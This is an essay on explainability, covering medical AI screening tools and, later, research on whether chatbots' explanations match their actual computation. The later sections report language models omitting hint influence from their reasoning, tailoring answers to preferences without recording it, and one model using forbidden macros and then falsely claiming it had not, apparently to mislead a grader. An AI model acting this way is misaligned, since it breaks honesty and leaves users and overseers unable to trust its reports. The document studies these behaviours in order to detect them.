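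A system that works well in one setting can also do poorly in another. All the readings in the Swedish trial took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez cites a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because of failures like this, a hospital can't assume that a system's record elsewhere will hold for its own patients. But testing the system on those patients is a more direct way to find the problem than an explanation, so these failures don't show that an explanation would be enough.

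The objection that patients must choose among treatments is harder for reliabilists to answer. Suppose an AI recommends surgery for an in situ cancer because its developers trained it to maximise survival. The recommendation could be right about survival and still be poor advice for a woman who would accept a small extra risk to avoid an operation. She needs to know what the system was trained to maximise and what to expect from each option. This problem doesn't arise for the screening AI because it doesn't recommend treatment, and doctors confirm a cancer from tissue before they treat it.

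### Explanations for a recipient and a purpose

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) develop a medical version of the pragmatic view that a good explanation depends on who is asking. They call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the conclusions its purpose requires. They say it makes no sense to ask whether a system is explainable without specifying an audience and a purpose.

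Their main example is a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients will regain consciousness after a brain injury. It was 88% accurate on patients from outside the training data. It correctly predicted the recovery of seven of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for letting families withdraw life support. The model is a weighted sum of nine inputs, such as age and activity in known areas of the brain, so a person could calculate its output by hand.

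Nyrup and Robinson consider this explanation enough for neuroscientists, who can compare the weights with earlier findings. A doctor deciding whether to use the model at a hospital with different patients needs more, because depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect the brain activity the model relies on, and nobody knows whether they would make its predictions wrong. If a blood test also points to recovery, a doctor treating one patient needs to know whether the test is independent evidence or another sign of the same brain activity.

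The example counts against the idea that a simple model is automatically explainable, because the knowledge the doctors lack is about brains. It also shows the limits of the definition. Nyrup and Robinson accept that astrology could be a good explanation for a patient's relatives if the only purpose were to give them a coherent story. They reply that truth is nearly always a purpose too, and that people should openly debate which purposes matter. That seems right, but it means their framework can't determine what patients are owed until someone has argued for a purpose on ethical grounds.

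### Whether explanations help clinicians notice errors

One purpose that nearly everyone accepts is catching the AI's mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues on patients with acute respiratory failure. In it, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and about half of them also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

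| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. Jabbour argued that for explanations to help, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

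Newer studies confirm that wrong advice is dangerous, but they provide less evidence about explanations. According to Sánchez's October 2026 review, a model's errors misled doctors in one trial even though they had been trained to use AI, and mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Sánchez treats these results as preliminary because they come from single studies or artificial settings. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a November 2026 review, finds that explanations can raise, lower or have no effect on clinicians' trust. It gives no reason to expect that adding an explanation will make that trust more accurate.

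*Evaluating Explainability* (January 2026) proposes testing explanations of medical images for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Under this scheme, Jabbour's experiment tests usefulness, and even a perfectly faithful explanation could fail it. The evidence so far doesn't justify relying on explanations as the main protection against a bad model.

### What the radiologist, the hospital and the patient are owed

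A radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the AI on one examination. For this, the marks and a clear account of what each score means are more useful than a description of the network. The interim report provides such an account:

| Risk score | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.2 |
| 8 to 9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 72.3 |
| Highest 1% (part of score 10) | 277.6 |

Radiologists should also know which information the AI doesn't use. Similarly, Nyrup and Robinson describe clinicians using a sepsis-detection tool who wanted to know its inputs, how developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't ask what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

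The hospital chooses the system, so it is owed evidence about the version it is buying and the chance to test it on its own machines and patients. It then has to monitor the results, as Lång and colleagues recommend. If it wants to let the AI clear women without a radiologist, it can't rely on the Swedish trial, because a radiologist read every examination in that trial. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, similarly concludes that there is a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

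*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) reports that patients and doctors want to understand the risks and benefits of using AI, and recommends telling them about its data, performance, possible bias and uncertainties. A woman invited to screening should therefore learn that an AI will help read her images, that a radiologist makes the decision, and how often the two together miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. If she is called back, the radiologist can show her the suspicious area and tell her that most women who are called back don't have cancer.

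A proven record is no longer enough for a woman whose cancer the screening missed. She may want to know whether the AI marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, or whether the AI gave her scan a low score and so only one radiologist read it. She has the same interest in objecting as a driver whom Uber has barred from its app. The hospital can answer her without explaining the network, but only if it has kept the AI's score and marks and the radiologist's decision.

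## Chatbots that explain their own answers

A screening system like Transpara produces scores and marks, but a chatbot also replies when users ask how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares one such reply with what happened inside the model. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two computations running in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other found the last digit using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

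When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same parallel computations as before. They think the model's explanation didn't match its computation because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which no text described.

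### Cause, method and evidence

The schoolbook account is false as a description of what the model did. But it is a correct way to add, and anyone can use it to check the answer. A user who asks "how did you get that?" might want to know what caused the answer, see a method that supports it, or have evidence that it is right. Suppose the refused loan applicant asks a chatbot which lender to try next:

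| What the user might want | For 36 + 59 | For the choice of lender |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of the answer | An estimate of the total and a rule for the last digit | Whatever made the chatbot pick this lender |
| A method that supports it | Adding the ones, carrying, adding the tens | A comparison of fees and interest rates |
| Evidence that it is right | Doing the sum by hand | The lenders' current terms |

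Someone who can check the method for the sum hardly needs to know what caused the chatbot's answer, because the method proves it. Reasons for choosing a lender can't prove the choice is right, since a chatbot could list three real advantages of one lender and leave out its high fees. If the applicant knew that the chatbot had picked this lender because of a remark earlier in the conversation, they would have a reason to look for what was missing.

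Sometimes the reason a model gives for its answer is also what caused the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were already active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

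In other cases, the model described work it apparently hadn't done. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have calculated it, though the researchers found no trace of a calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the suppression experiment, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that the model's explanations sometimes match its computation and sometimes don't, but not how often.

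### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, measured how often this text leaves out something that changed the answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

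Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each of 498 questions came with six different hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was lowest (35.5%) for hints saying that the model had given this answer before, and highest (79.4%) for hints saying that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

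These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young used more explicit hints and counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Classifying the same responses by a different method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Chua and Evans's comparison between models is more reliable because it used one test. A DeepSeek model without special training for reasoning tasks described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1.

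*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. Young reduced this problem by using the least random setting and counting only switches to the option in the hint. Hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument.

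Users who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may go too far, because the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and some models may have stated their choice without explaining it, though users who see only the answer are equally uninformed either way.

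Chatbots can now also read a user's emails and files, which gives them other ways to pick up what the user would like to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, appear, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's politics or other leanings appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails or browsing history. The researchers then checked whether the answer matched the user's preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it:

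unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers match the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, the rate of unrecorded tailoring is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For all 15 models, this rate was higher, by 0.03 to 0.21, when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's own message. Instructing models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring to preferences in the user's message increased.

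Some of this may not be tailoring. A model that ignored the emails and always took the same side would match the user's preference half the time, and its reasoning would be accurate without mentioning the emails. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm side without information about the user's preference, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

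An explanation that leaves something out can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model might decide that a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer then predicts its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

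gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the share of observers' errors it removes, so raising their accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. In tests on 7,000 pairs of cases, gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. By subject, the average gain was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. The observers were five other language models, so the study doesn't show that people would benefit as much.

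Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks, which *From Plausible to Actionable* considers unlikely. But the advantage is small compared with total gains of 30% to 36%, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to the first one's workings.

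Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can improve people's predictions of a model's answers without giving the true cause of those answers. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, because the schoolbook method also gives the correct answer.

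### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to translate what happens inside the model without asking the model for an account. Between reading words and producing words, a language model works with long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One turns an activation h into a short text. The other sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the average of

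‖h − ĥ‖²

If the text leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the activation well. The researchers report the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Good reconstruction doesn't make a text true, since the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one, because paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. They also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. The texts improved on these during training, though on one only from 83% to 86%.

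A stronger test was to edit a text and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the text suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended with "mouse" or a word that rhymed with it.

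The texts also contain made-up details. One named a Korean chronicle that never appeared in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. General themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. But the researchers could check only claims about what the model had read, not claims about what it was planning or believed, which a user would most want explained. Before the main training, the system also learned from summaries by another Claude model, which had to guess what a language model would attend to in a passage. It therefore started from plausible guesses, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition from human accounts. The method is also too costly to be practical for conversations of more than about ten thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

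For now, the method is best at suggesting what to investigate. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. Because the user had asked the model to run code, they would have assumed that the code had confirmed the answer.

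### Explaining decisions by reasons

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people affected by a decision can often judge it without knowing how the system works. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks a similar explanation is usually enough for software that does a person's job, since a neural network and a brain are both too complex to follow step by step.

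The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. It is easier to predict a chess program by assuming it wants to win than by reading its code. Zerilli uses the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "it believes that snow indicates a wolf" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

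Zerilli requires an explanation to be brief and to predict the system's behaviour about as well as people's stated reasons predict their own behaviour. The factors it cites must be "in fact operative", so that someone who knew them could predict the same outcome if events were replayed. Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are necessary when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

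Suppose the bank lets a chatbot decide on loans and write the letters, and the applicant's refusal letter cites the missed payment. The bank reruns the case without the missed payment, and the chatbot still refuses. The bank then changes only the applicant's name, and the chatbot approves. The missed payment could have justified a refusal, but it wasn't the reason for this one. The letter therefore fails Zerilli's standard, and it would also fail the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures fails in the same way.

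Zerilli's argument therefore doesn't excuse a chatbot that gives good reasons it didn't act on. But it makes such cases look rarer than they are, because it assumes that these systems are too simple to deceive anyone. Zerilli was writing about systems trained to make one kind of prediction, with a separate method to explain them. A chatbot produces both the answer and the explanation, and has learned from human writing what a good explanation looks like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its program falsely stating that it had used none. A translation of its activations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the translation could be wrong about the motive.

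The addition example also shows that Zerilli's replay test can't always tell operative factors from factors that merely predict. The schoolbook method predicts the model's answers, even though carrying the 1 was not operative. This matters little for sums but more for loans. Zerilli accepts that an explanation citing race could be valuable if it predicted a model's scores, even if the model had used only criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. An applicant might learn from it that the outcome was unfair, but would look for the error in a factor the model hadn't used.

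### What a provider owes for advice

Most legal duties to explain apply only to decisions about someone, such as a refusal of credit. A chatbot that recommends a lender makes no such decision, because the applicant is free to ignore the advice. But the applicant may spend money or miss a better offer because of it, and so has an interest in knowing how far to trust it.

Demanding a full causal account of every answer would be unreasonable. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Providers can more easily show what the chatbot did outside its own network, including which files it read, whether it ran any code and what the code returned. In the test with the rigged tool, such a record would have shown the user the 492.

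A chatbot's explanations can also disclose influences that the user couldn't guess, such as a payment from a lender or a preference the chatbot picked up from old emails. People expect the same disclosure from a financial adviser who earns a commission. A provider knows about its own payments and instructions. To find out whether an email mattered, it can run the question again without the email, several times if the answers vary. Doing this for every conversation would be expensive, but a provider could test a sample and publish the results, and run the test on request when a lot of money or someone's health is at stake.

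A simpler proposal is to label each explanation as a justification and note that it may not describe how the chatbot reached its answer. This would be enough for the sum, because it removes the false claim about carrying the 1 and the user can still check the method. The note should use "may not" rather than "does not", because in the preeclampsia case the stated reason was also the cause of the answer.

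When a chatbot gives advice, labelling its reasoning a justification isn't enough. All the hints in Young's experiment pointed to wrong answers, and models still wrote out reasoning that led to them. The label would have been accurate, but readers couldn't have used it to tell which answers to doubt. If a chatbot can argue equally well for either of two lenders, its argument for one is poor evidence that the applicant should choose it. The applicant also can't learn what influenced a particular answer from a label that appears on every answer. If the provider has rerun the question, the applicant would learn more from a note such as "Without your remark about preferring a local bank, the recommendation would have been a different lender."
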